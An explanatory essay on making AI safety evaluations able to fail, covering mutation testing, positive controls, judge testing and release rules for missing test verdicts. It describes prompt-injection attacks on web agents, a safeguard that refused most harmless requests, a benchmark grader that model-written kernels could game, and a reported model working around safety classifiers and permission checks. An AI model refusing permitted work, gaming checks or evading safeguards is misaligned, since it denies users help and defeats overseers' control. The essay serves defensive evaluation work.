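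A benign pair also can't show that the agent noticed the attack. Wu and colleagues placed some injections in hidden text, which an agent working only from screenshots can't see. Such an agent could pass the benign task and get credit for resisting an instruction it never read. Testers therefore need a separate record of what the agent read. They can also use a scripted attacker to confirm that the harmful action was possible.

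Wu and colleagues included another control, in which the risky page element was present but nobody had added any persuasive text. For example, a page for choosing university courses might contain a field for a credit card number. With the SeeAct harness, the injection tasks succeeded 50.0% of the time in this control, compared with 49.4% when the page contained an explicit attack. The agent filled in whatever fields were on the page, so a high attack success rate doesn't always mean that an attacker fooled the agent.

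Matched harmless requests can also expose an agent that refuses too much. The AgentHarm benchmark pairs 176 harmful requests to agents with 176 harmless ones. Pan and colleagues tested SafeJudge, a safeguard in which the model first decides whether a request is safe. For GPT-5.4 mini, SafeJudge raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 38.6% to 66.4%, but the overall accuracy they report implies that the share of harmless requests handled correctly fell from about 94% to 57%. Their own safeguard refused fewer harmful requests, 57.4%, but still handled about 87% of the harmless ones correctly.

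### How much is incapacity worth?

An agent's inability to complete an attack can reasonably count as protection for now. If the agent can't complete an attacker's bank transfer, the user keeps the money, whatever the reason. The 9% in the example is therefore a better estimate of completed attacks than 20% for the version a team is about to release, as long as the test resembles real use.

The usual reply is that this protection disappears as agents improve. Suppose a better model reads the planted instruction in 95% of episodes and finishes 95% of those runs, but still complies at the same 20% rate. The attack rate would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20, or about 18%, which is double the earlier rate.

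Whether that happens depends on whether resistance to attacks improves too, and the evidence is mixed. The original WASP attacks no longer work on recent models, which suggests that resistance to simple attacks has improved. On ShellBench, the three models with the highest pass rates also had the fewest safety failures, between 9.4% and 12.2% of runs, although criteria that penalise omissions favour capable models. Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth on pass rate and failed a safety criterion about twice as often as the leader. Better agents aren't necessarily easier to attack, but a team can't assume that agents will become more resistant to attacks as they become more capable.

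An agent's inability to finish tasks also gives little protection when an attacker can choose the task. An attacker who knows that agents get lost in long tasks can pick a short one. For example, one of the attacker goals in WASP is to make the user's profile public, which takes one change on a settings page. The attacker can also try many times. If each planted page has an independent 9% chance of success, an agent that handles ten such pages has a 61% chance of completing at least one attack. Even an agent that gets lost may have done part of the damage before it stops.

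I would therefore count an agent's inability to do harm as a reason to lower the estimated risk of releasing it, but not as a defence. I would also repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes.

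## How can a test suite be shown capable of failing?

Every problem described so far leaves the test passing, so more passes won't reveal them. To find out whether a test can fail, someone has to break the thing it tests and rerun the test. Software engineers do this with mutation testing, in which a tool automatically introduces many small faults. Testers of AI systems can use positive controls, which are inputs or systems they already know to be bad.

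### Why line coverage can't answer the question

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, is the most common measure of a test suite. But a test can execute a line without checking it, as rotten green tests do. *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2011) gives an example from Jaxen, a Java library for searching XML documents. The test passes a list of valid search patterns to the parser and ignores the results. It executes 83% of the parser's statements but would pass even if the parser always returned garbage.

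Adding an assertion to a test doesn't necessarily make the test fail when the code breaks. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives an example in which a calculator starts at 0, a test adds 6, and an assertion checks that the result is even. Coverage is 100%, but if someone deletes the code that does the adding, the value stays at 0, which is also even, and the test still passes.

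In *Covered Is Not Checked*, Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026) examined the branch decisions, such as which way an `if` statement goes, that tests covered in 11 Java projects. They forced each decision to go the other way, and in 18% of cases no test failed.

### Mutation testing step by step

Here is a simple version of the chat service's filter:

```python
from functools import lru_cache

@lru_cache                            # remembers recent answers
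def content_filter(request):
    text = request.lower()
    if len(text) > MAX_LENGTH:
        return True                   # too long to score, so block it
    score = harm_score(text)          # between 0 and 1
    return score >= 0.5
```

The `handle` function from the section on mocks calls this filter and returns a reply with no text if the filter blocks the request.

Mutation testing works as follows:

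1. The tool runs the tests on the original program and sets aside any that fail or give inconsistent results.
2. It makes a copy of the program with one small fault, called a mutant. Typical faults are a swapped operator, a changed constant or a deleted statement.
3. It runs the tests on the mutant.
4. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived.
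5. It goes back to the original program and makes the next mutant.

For example, changing `>=` to `<` makes the filter let through the requests with the highest scores. The filter test then fails on its first request, so it kills this mutant.

In a study of deployed checks, Xu asked a similar question but relied on builds that had broken on their own. With mutation testing, testers don't have to wait for a broken build or argue about whether it is broken.

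To kill a mutant, a test has to meet four conditions. It must reach the fault, the fault must change the program's state (the values it is working with), the change must reach the output, and a check must examine that part of the output. Each mutant below survives the filter test because one condition isn't met:

| Unmet condition | Mutant | Why it survives | What could kill it |
|---|---|---|---|
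| The test reaches the fault | Requests over the length limit return `False` | None of the 200 requests is that long | A long disallowed request |
| The fault changes the state | The filter no longer converts text to lower case | All 200 requests are already in lower case | A request in capitals |
| The change reaches the output | The filter subtracts 0.1 from every score | All 200 requests score above 0.9 | A request that scores 0.55 |
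| A check examines the output | A blocked reply contains the model's answer | The test looks only at `blocked` | An assertion that `text` is empty |

The last mutant is the most alarming and the only one that needs a new assertion. The others need new inputs. Rahman and colleagues found that, in their Java projects, the existing inputs never changed the path the program took for 53% of surviving mutants. For the other 47%, the path changed but no test failed.

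### The mutation score

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If a tool deletes the line `@lru_cache`, the filter gets slower but gives the same answers, so no test of its answers can fail. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and the mutation score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the tool makes 40 mutants of the filter and the suite kills 27. Someone reads the 13 survivors and finds that 4 are equivalent. The score is 27/(40 − 4), or 75%. The other 9 survivors are faults that the suite would miss.

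No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so this step usually takes human effort. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Some researchers ignore the problem and divide by all distinct mutants, which here would give 27/40, or 67.5%. Others leave out mutants in code that no test runs. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), that choice alone raises one score from 26% to 41%, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

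The mutation score is the closest available estimate of how often a suite would catch a faulty system, which determines how strongly a pass suggests that the system works. If real faults resembled the mutants, a faulty filter would pass 25% of the time. A 10% chance of a fault before testing, as in the earlier example, would then fall to 2.7% after a pass.

### Finding tests that kill nothing

A mutation score describes a whole suite. To judge individual tests, a team can run every test on every mutant and record the results in a table. This takes longer than an ordinary run, in which tools often stop testing a mutant once one test has killed it.

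| Test | Filter never blocks | Filter always blocks | Long requests get through | Blocked reply contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests, real filter | Killed | Survived | Survived | Survived |
| Disallowed requests, `send` replaced by a mock | Survived | Survived | Survived | Survived |
| Harmless requests get an answer | Survived | Killed | Survived | Survived |

The second test, the one from the section on mocks that checks only its own setup, detects none of the faults. Neither a coverage report nor a count of assertions would reliably expose it. A rotten green test would usually have a row like this too. The last two columns show faults that no test detects.

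A row without kills is a reason to look at the test, but doesn't prove the test is vacuous. The test may check something that no mutant changed, such as how the service handles a lost network connection. Conversely, a test with no assertions may still kill mutants that crash the program.

Only the third test, which sends harmless requests, would catch a filter that blocks everything.

### Methods that do nothing

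Niedermayr and colleagues used a much cruder kind of mutant. They deleted the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class) and ran the tests that use it. If the method had to return something, they made it return a fixed value, such as `false` in one mutant and `true` in another. They call a method pseudo-tested if tests run it but none fail on any of its mutants.

In 14 Java projects, the average share of pseudo-tested methods was 11% for unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 35% for system tests, which run a whole program and check the end result. In one project it was 71%. The difference is relevant to AI agent evaluations, which also run a large system and often check only the end result.

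Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the study on 21 projects. They found pseudo-tested methods in every one, 2,540 out of 28,808 in total (9%), with shares ranging from 1% to 46%. Several came from faults like those in earlier sections:

- In Amazon's software kit for its cloud services, the assertion was inside a mock network connection. If the code never called the mock, the assertion never ran.
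- In Apache Commons Codec, a test looped over pairs of names to check whether they sound alike, but asserted nothing. When the researchers added the assertion, the first pair turned out to be wrong.
- In Apache Commons IO, a method should write the same data to two places. The test checked only that the two copies matched, and they also matched when both were empty.

The maintainers accepted all the repairs the researchers proposed. But when the researchers reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with developers from three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests. Many of the others were probably too trivial to matter, so a team short of time could start with the methods that implement its safeguards.

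Deleting a method's entire body can also reveal gaps that ordinary mutation testing misses. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, an ordinary mutation tool made 69 mutants of the `load` method, and the tests killed all of them because each one crashed the program. Yet no test failed when the researchers deleted the method's body, because the tests never checked what the method did.

The approach also needs few mutants. *Descartes* (2018), which describes the tool used in that study, gives an example in which two of these mutants exposed a badly tested method. An ordinary tool made 45 mutants for the same method. For the content filter, the two mutants are "never blocks" and "always blocks", and the main filter test kills only the first. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls a method partially tested if one of its two mutants survives.

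### Checked coverage

Schuler and Zeller proposed checked coverage, a measure that needs only one run of each test. Their tool traces the value in each assertion back through the record of the run and marks every statement that contributed to it. Checked coverage is the share of statements marked. For the Jaxen test without assertions, it is 0%.

On seven Java projects, statement coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage 43%. When the researchers removed 75% of the assertions at random, checked coverage fell by 23% on average. The mutation score fell by only 14%, probably because many mutants crash the program, which makes a test fail even without assertions.

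However, an assertion can be too loose to catch faults in the statements that produced the value it checks. Adding one assertion to the Jaxen test, that the parser's result is not null, raised checked coverage from 0% to 65%, but the test would still pass if the parser returned almost any other value. Rahman and colleagues found that 19% of the branch outcomes that this method counts as checked could be reversed without any test failing. The tests also detected 4,763 reversals of outcomes that the method had not counted as checked. Checked coverage is therefore useful for finding neglected code, but only breaking the code shows whether a test would fail.

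### Do mutants resemble real faults?

A high mutation score is reassuring only if tests that kill mutants also catch real bugs. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024), a talk about earlier research, reports on 357 real faults in five programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also detected more of these faults, and differences in coverage did not explain this.

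*Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites a large analysis by Papadakis and colleagues that found only a weak correlation between mutation score and fault detection among suites of the same size. Bigger suites tend to kill more mutants and find more bugs, so a higher score may partly reflect size. This weakens comparisons between suites but matters less for a single surviving mutant, which is still a fault that the suite misses.

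The best evidence from industry is *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,502 bugs that Google's developers had marked as high priority. The researchers made mutants of the code before and after each bug was repaired. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), they found at least one mutant that survived the old tests but not the test that came with the repair. A surviving mutant would have pointed to a problem that a coverage report would have missed, because the old tests already covered the faulty changes. Nobody can know, though, whether the developer would have responded with the right test.

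The researchers examined 50 of the other 459 bugs. In 27 cases, stronger or additional mutation rules could have helped. The remaining 23 had no obvious matching mutant, for example because the configuration or the specification was wrong.

### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Google doesn't calculate mutation scores, because its code is too large to mutate completely and developers can't tell from a score what to do. Its system instead shows developers surviving mutants during code review. It mutates only changed lines that tests already cover, makes one mutant per line and shows at most seven per file. Limiting each line to one mutant loses little, because on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, either all survived or none did.

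By 2021, the system had made almost 15 million mutants. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they tended to change alongside it and the fewer new mutants survived. Testing didn't increase in this way for files where developers saw only coverage results, though this wasn't a randomised experiment.

Meta also uses mutation testing. Petrović and colleagues describe a system at the company, then called Facebook, that learned its mutation rules from changes that had introduced real bugs. Meta has since combined mutation testing with tests generated by language models. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists both companies among those reporting success with the method.

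Language models can also write the mutants. Wang and colleagues gave their models examples of similar real bugs and trained them on mutants known to resemble real bugs. For 1,991 real Java bugs, they checked whether the tests that expose each bug also detected its mutants. The detection rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method based on language models.

Kiele and colleagues showed the model the tests and asked it for a faulty program that would pass all of them. They then used a much larger hidden set of tests to confirm that the fault was real. This worked in 88% of attempts on one set of Python problems and 79% on another. Without the tests in the prompt, the rates were 12% and 23%, and for an ordinary rule-based tool they were 4% and 6%. The original suites had only about three to eight tests per problem, so a larger suite would probably be harder to evade.

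A team could do the same with a content filter by asking a model to write a broken version that passes every safety test. The mutation score from such mutants would be low by design, but each one that passes reveals a gap in the tests.

### A benchmark checker that accepted zeros

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used mutation testing on the grader of KernelBench, a benchmark that asks AI models to write GPU kernels (programs that perform a calculation on a graphics processor). The official check runs a kernel on five sets of random numbers and compares the output with a reference, allowing small differences because correct programs can round differently. Researchers also use the check as a reward when training models, so a model could learn to write kernels that pass without being correct.

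The study had five steps:

1. A language model wrote correct kernels for 188 problems, and the researchers checked them automatically against the benchmark's reference.
2. A program applied 124 rules to the kernels and made 10,303 mutants.
3. The researchers removed mutants that didn't compile, duplicated another mutant or were equivalent to the original. That left 8,253.
4. For each of these, they looked for a valid input on which it demonstrably failed. They found one for 7,384 mutants.
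5. They ran the official check on those 7,384. It caught 6,136 and missed 1,248, or 16.9%.

Step 4 avoids the problem of equivalent mutants, because every mutant in the final count has a known failing input. But it may also overstate how well the check works. If the 869 mutants without a known failing input were all real faults, the miss rate would be 25.7%.

The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of fault (this breakdown covers 7,362 of the mutants):

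| Kind of fault | Mutants | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | Adding instead of subtracting |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Swapping rows and columns |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | Handling ties differently |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | Skipping the last few elements |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | Not waiting for parallel work to finish |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | Storing numbers with too few digits |

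One rule, which stores results at half the usual precision, accounts for 169 of the roughly 213 missed precision faults. Without it, the miss rate for precision faults would be about 50%, still the highest in the table.

One failure involved softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The test problem applies it to 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The check allows an error of 0.01, about 4,000 times the average share, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every time.

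More random inputs wouldn't have exposed some faults. The official inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel can leave out a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and still give the right answer on every one. More extreme inputs can make a test reject correct kernels, because rounding differences can exceed the tolerance when the numbers are large and of mixed sign. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that generates such inputs, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. A test therefore needs a known-good case that must pass as well as known-bad cases that must fail.

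The researchers then used the table of mutants and inputs to choose better inputs. Two inputs per problem chosen this way caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the official five. When the researchers chose inputs using half of the mutants and tested them on the other half, the inputs caught 94.8%.

These rates apply to faults that the 124 rules can produce, on one generation of graphics processor. As a small check on realism, the researchers had a model write 60 optimised kernels. Of the three that were wrong, one didn't compile and the other two had faults that fitted categories in the table.

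### Positive controls for safety evaluations

Mutation rules work on a filter's source code, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and changing one of them is unlikely to produce a recognisable fault. Testers can make larger changes on purpose:

| Control | What a sound evaluation should report | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the safeguard | More failures than with the safeguard | The result doesn't depend on the safeguard |
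| Use a model that always complies | Failure on nearly all harmful requests | The requests or the grader don't work |
| Use a model that always refuses | Success on harmful requests, failure on harmless ones | Nothing measures whether the system is useful |
| Use a model that returns nothing | Missing results, or failure on every useful task | Empty output counts as safe or successful |

The first control is easy to run on the filter test, which should fail when the filter is switched off. But the test stops at the first failed assertion, so its failure shows only that the first request can cause a failure. If each of the 200 requests is a separate test, all 200 should fail, and any that pass need investigation.

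In an evaluation that grades the model's replies, removing the filter may not change the result because the model itself refuses the requests. The system may be safe, but the result doesn't show whether the filter works. To test the filter, the team needs a model that complies with them.

A stand-in model that always complies has to give replies realistic enough for the grader. The stub in the section on mocks replies "Sure, here is how to do that," which is enough when the test checks only whether the filter blocked the request. But a judge model could correctly label that reply safe, because it contains no instructions. To test a judge, a team needs replies that people have already confirmed to be harmful.

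The last two controls catch scoring that rewards inaction, as in the airline benchmark on which an agent that did nothing scored 38%. All the controls should go through the same software as ordinary runs, up to the final result that people read. A separate script could show that the grader works but would miss a build server that skips the whole suite.

### Planting violations for a judge to find

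Testers can check whether a judge model catches violations by adding known ones to correct runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a script handles every request correctly. A program then changed one step of a run so that, for example, the desk issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The test set contained 100 clean runs and 300 runs that each had one of six kinds of fault.

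One judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of each of these kinds, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs equally often. Without the clean runs for comparison, those percentages would have looked like evidence that the judge could detect these faults.

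Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, sees request and reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Larger model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Smaller model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

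(The last column covers only the 251 faults whose clean originals the judges also saw, so it isn't exactly the difference between the other two.)

The smaller model caught almost every fault because it flagged almost every run. The larger model did much better when it checked every step, but it missed most of the promises that the agent had invented. The test included four such promises. The larger model flagged one every time, and the other three only once in 42 runs.

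Even with zero false alarms in 100 clean runs, the judge's true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, 45% of the judge's alarms could be false.

### A script that plays the attacker

A test of a defence against prompt injection shows little if the attacks would have failed anyway. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) had this problem with the WASP benchmark in *CELLMATE*, which describes a browser sandbox that blocks any request to a website the user's task doesn't need. When they repeated WASP's attacks, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against each of the other models they tried.

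They therefore replaced the model with 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. The scripts carry out the attacker's actions directly, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's access key, to simulate an agent that the attacker fully controls. The sandbox blocked all 12.

Such a script needs its own control, because a bug in the script can also make the attack fail. The attack should succeed when the script runs with the sandbox switched off.

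All 12 goals required actions that the sandbox's policy prohibited. If the task allows the agent to post comments, the sandbox won't stop it from posting a harmful one. Meng and colleagues therefore left out WASP's Reddit attacks, in which the action is legitimate and only the content is harmful.

### When the fault appears only sometimes

A broken filter fails every time, but a language model may give a harmful reply only occasionally. If it does so with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no harmful reply in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

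1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply on each attempt, a 100-attempt test has a 63% chance of detecting at least one, so the model would still pass more than a third of the time.

| Rate of harmful replies | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful replies, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the chance of detection in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 55%. The attempts must also be independent. Sending one request 100 times gives little evidence about other requests, because the model may always refuse that one.

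A team can also check the whole evaluation this way, by taking a model that gives safe replies and randomly replacing each reply, with 1% probability, with a known harmful one. Over many repetitions, a 100-attempt evaluation should fail about 63% of the time. If it fails much less often, it is losing or misclassifying some of the harmful replies.

The same reasoning applies to mutants of a model-based system. The test needs several runs on both the mutant and the original, because one pass on a mutant doesn't prove that the test can't kill it, and one failure may be due to chance rather than the mutation.

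### Cost, realism and missing tests

Running a suite on many broken versions takes time. With 40 mutants and 200 requests, the filter test sends up to 8,000 requests. That is fine if the filter runs on the developer's machine, but it would be expensive if each request started an agent and a paid judge. Technical shortcuts can save much of the time. Du and colleagues cut the time to compile each mutant from about 200 seconds to 0.084 seconds, which reduces the total for 10,303 mutants from 24 days to less than 15 minutes. A team with a slow evaluation could run a few controls every time and run the larger set only when the harness, the judge or the tests change.

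Artificial faults can also differ from real ones in ways that affect the result. In some of Mohammadi's altered runs, the agent refunds the wrong amount but its final reply states the right one. When Mohammadi had a real agent handle the requests, its refund replies always stated the amount it had actually refunded. A judge that reads only the reply might therefore catch some real errors that it couldn't detect in the altered runs. Still, some evidence suggests that the artificial faults a test suite misses can indicate where it will miss others. Rahman and colleagues planted independent faults in their Java projects, and the tests were 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to miss them in code controlled by branches that could be reversed without making a test fail.

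Faults where something is missing are the hardest to simulate. A mutation tool changes code that exists, and someone has to think of a violation before planting it. Suppose the filter's scoring model was never trained on Welsh and none of the 200 requests is in Welsh. The suite could kill all 36 non-equivalent mutants while the filter let through every harmful request in Welsh.

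## What should be reported, and when should a missing result block a release?

Breaking the filter on purpose shows that a test can fail. Whoever approves a release also needs to know whether that test reached a verdict on the version they are about to ship. Suppose the release report for the chat service has one line about safety:

```
Safety checks: 10 passed
```

The harness that produced this line counts every check that didn't fail. The same ten results would look different if the harness stored five facts about each check: whether it applies to the product, whether it ran, whether its precondition held, what the verdict was, and, if there was no verdict, why.

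| Check | Applies | Ran | Precondition met | Verdict | Reason for absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks disallowed requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | |
| Filter blocks very long requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | |
| Filter blocks when its judge is offline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | |
| Blocked replies contain no text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | |
| Harmless requests get an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass | |
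| Filter blocks requests in German | Yes | Yes | No | None | File of requests was empty |
| Model refuses without the filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Judge declined to grade |
| Agent ignores planted instructions | Yes | Yes | No | None | Agent never opened the page |
| Users must log in | Yes | No | No | None | Identity server didn't start |
| Filter blocks disallowed images | No | No | | None | Service accepts only text |

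Of the nine checks that apply, five passed, none failed and four gave no verdict, so the failure rate is between 0% and 44%, depending on how many of those four would have failed.

"Ran" and "precondition met" need separate columns because the German test ran without its precondition being met. "Applies" needs its own column because an image test is irrelevant to a text-only service, and the team shouldn't have to justify leaving it out at every release. But marking a test "doesn't apply" is also the easiest way to hide a skip, so the team should decide which tests apply before the run and review that decision when the product changes.

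For a check with many items, the report that people read must also include counts, such as "200 planned, 200 sent, 169 graded, 0 unsafe". Under the rules Evron used for code scanners, a loss is still silent if it is recorded only in a log.

### Precedents from computer security and medicine

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly grants it. They reasoned that designers make mistakes, and that when a system lists who may enter, a mistake usually keeps out someone who should get in, and that person complains. If the system instead lists who may not enter, a mistake lets someone in and may go unnoticed.

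A release process that blocks only on reported failures is like the second system, because it treats a lost result as "no objection". If the process requires passes instead, like the first system, a lost result stops the release and a developer finds out why.

Medical researchers have a related problem when scans are too blurred to read or blood samples spoil. Under STARD 2015, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should explain how they handled both indeterminate and missing results. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80, negative for 5 and unreadable for 15. The detection rate is 94% (80/85) if researchers leave out the unreadable results, and 80% if they count them as missed cases. A test harness that records "no verdict" as "pass" does the equivalent of telling the 15 patients with unreadable results that they are healthy.

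Neither precedent settles whether a missing result should always stop a release. Fail-closed handling in a live safeguard turns away users, whereas in a test suite it usually delays the release by a few hours or days. Suppose, as in the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that the filter is faulty and the missing test would catch 80% of faults. Waiting a day for the test then prevents a bad release 8% of the time. The wait is worthwhile if releasing a broken filter would do more than 12.5 times as much harm as the delay. The harm probably exceeds that threshold for most content filters, but not for most fonts.

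### Four release rules

The simplest rule is to treat any skip as a failure. Rails, a web application framework, does this on its build server. In Code Climate's copy of *tools/test_common.rb*, a shared Rails test file, the code replaces the `skip` function when it runs on the build server. The replacement fails the test and prints the reason for the attempted skip, along with a note that tests should be skipped only when a machine lacks something they need, and that this "should never happen on CI".

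The rule suits a project that controls its build machines and can install everything the tests need. It wouldn't suit Python's own test suite, since no single operating system can run all of it. Rails also keeps the original function under the name `force_skip`, so developers can still skip a test deliberately, and reviewers can find every such skip by searching for that name.

A second rule sets how many tests must finish with a pass or a fail. If the number is 200 and only 199 do, the build fails. This catches test files the runner never found and tests someone deleted, which a ban on skips would miss. It doesn't catch a real test replaced by a trivial one, because the total stays the same.

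Teams can also allow skips that have an owner and an expiry date. In *Skip tests in Scout*, Elastic describes skips as usually temporary and asks developers of its data tool Kibana to open a tracking issue and link it in a comment beside the skip. It doesn't ask for an owner or an end date, and a comment can't make a build fail, so nothing in this procedure stops a temporary skip from becoming permanent.

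The fourth rule blocks a release only if a designated safety test has no verdict.

| Rule | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skip is a failure | Every explicit skip | Early returns, empty loops, deleted tests | Blocks releases when a machine or service is down |
| Expected number of tests | Skipped, deleted and undiscovered tests | A real test replaced by a dummy | Someone must update the number |
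| Owner and expiry date | Skips that people forgot | Faults that appear before the date | Paperwork for each skip |
| Designated tests | Any missing verdict on the list | Gaps in all other tests | Someone must choose and maintain the list |

For most teams, the best choice is probably the fourth rule combined with the third:

```python
from datetime import date

REQUIRED = ["filter blocks disallowed requests", "users must log in"]

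def reasons_to_block(records, waivers, version, today):
    assert REQUIRED, "no required checks listed"
    reasons = []
    for name in REQUIRED:
        verdicts = {r.verdict for r in records
                    if r.name == name and r.version == version}
        if "fail" in verdicts:
            reasons.append(f"{name}: failed")
        elif "pass" not in verdicts and waivers.get(name, date.min) < today:
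            reasons.append(f"{name}: no verdict")
    return reasons
```

The loop goes through the list of required checks rather than the results, so a deleted test blocks the release just as a skipped one does. The records can come from several machines, but they must all be for the version being released. A waiver permits a release without a verdict until a set date, but it never excuses a failure.

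The first line of the function prevents the gate from approving everything when the list is empty. Like any other check, the gate needs to be tested on a known-bad case, such as a set of records with one required verdict removed.

### The case against strictness

A strict rule can block sound releases because a server was down. Suppose a suite has 200 checks, each with an independent 0.5% chance of giving no verdict because of an infrastructure fault. Suppose also that 10% of releases are faulty and the suite catches 80% of those. Every rule below blocks a release if a check fails, and the rules differ only in how they treat missing verdicts.

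| Rule for missing verdicts | Sound releases blocked | Share of blocked releases that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 200 blocks | 63% | 14% |
| Any of the 200 blocks, after one automatic retry | 0.5% | 95% |
| Only five designated checks block | 2.5% | 78% |

Under the first rule, six out of seven blocked releases have nothing wrong with them, so developers will soon stop taking the gate seriously. A single retry solves most of the problem in this example. The retry should apply only to missing verdicts, because rerunning a failed test until it passes hides faults. It also helps only if the causes of missing verdicts are independent between attempts. An outage that lasts all afternoon will prevent a verdict both times, and so will software that crashes its test on every run. Software that keeps crashing its test should be treated as suspect rather than given a waiver, since nearly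 all the builds that Xu's harness skipped were broken.

People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians in hospitals overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Micco reported in 2016 that 84% of transitions from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test. A Google tool quarantined the flakiest tests, removing them from the path to release and filing a bug. Micco warned that this could hide a real fault in the code. A quarantined safety test is in effect skipped, so it should need a waiver like any other skipped test.

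A gate should also keep its normal records when someone overrides it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped a safeguard from blocking. The setting also turned off logging, so reviewers couldn't later find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

Another objection is that strict rules encourage evasion. A developer who can't skip a test may delete it or make it return early, which is worse than an explicit skip. The dummy test that got the Thrift build going again was this kind of evasion. A list of required verdicts catches deletions, and a detector for rotten green tests catches most early returns. Neither helps if the developer can edit the list unseen, so someone else should have to approve changes to it.

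Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Although these and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a coding agent trying to finish a task may be able to edit the tests when a release is blocked, so the list of required checks should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

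I think the strongest objection to blocking a release is that delay isn't always safe. The release may fix a security hole that attackers are already using. In that case, the right comparison is with the version users have now, and a short waiver signed by a named person makes sense.

### What reading transcripts adds

The five-field record is reliable only if the software fills it in correctly. Liu's ungraded airline episodes each had a stored score, and nothing in the score showed that the grader hadn't run, though someone who read the transcripts could have noticed.

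Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that such reading should be a standard part of evaluation. They define log analysis as the systematic study of everything an agent received, did and produced, including how the grader reached its decision. They collect cases in which it changed a result. UK AISI found that it had underestimated models' hacking abilities because the harness scored models as failing when they refused the task or stopped engaging. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found a scoring bug that had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured performance by 16%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, errors like these make a model look safer than it is.

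Their own case study covers 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench:

1. They looked for tasks that almost no agent completed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly.
2. They gave two judge models the transcripts, the airline's policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.
3. They checked every task by hand.

Half of the tasks were flawed. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) was 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, which works out to about 1.6% on the flawed ones.

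The judges were useful for finding candidates but flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues confirmed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The human check came after the judges' verdicts, so it wasn't fully independent of them. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, as a separate manual review at Amazon gave a different answer on nine of the 50 tasks.

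This audit could not have found vacuous passes, where an agent passes a task without doing anything, because its judges had instructions to stop at once if a run was not marked as a failure. That is a serious gap, since the agent that did nothing had scored so well on this benchmark. Someone who audits a safety suite should start with the passes instead.

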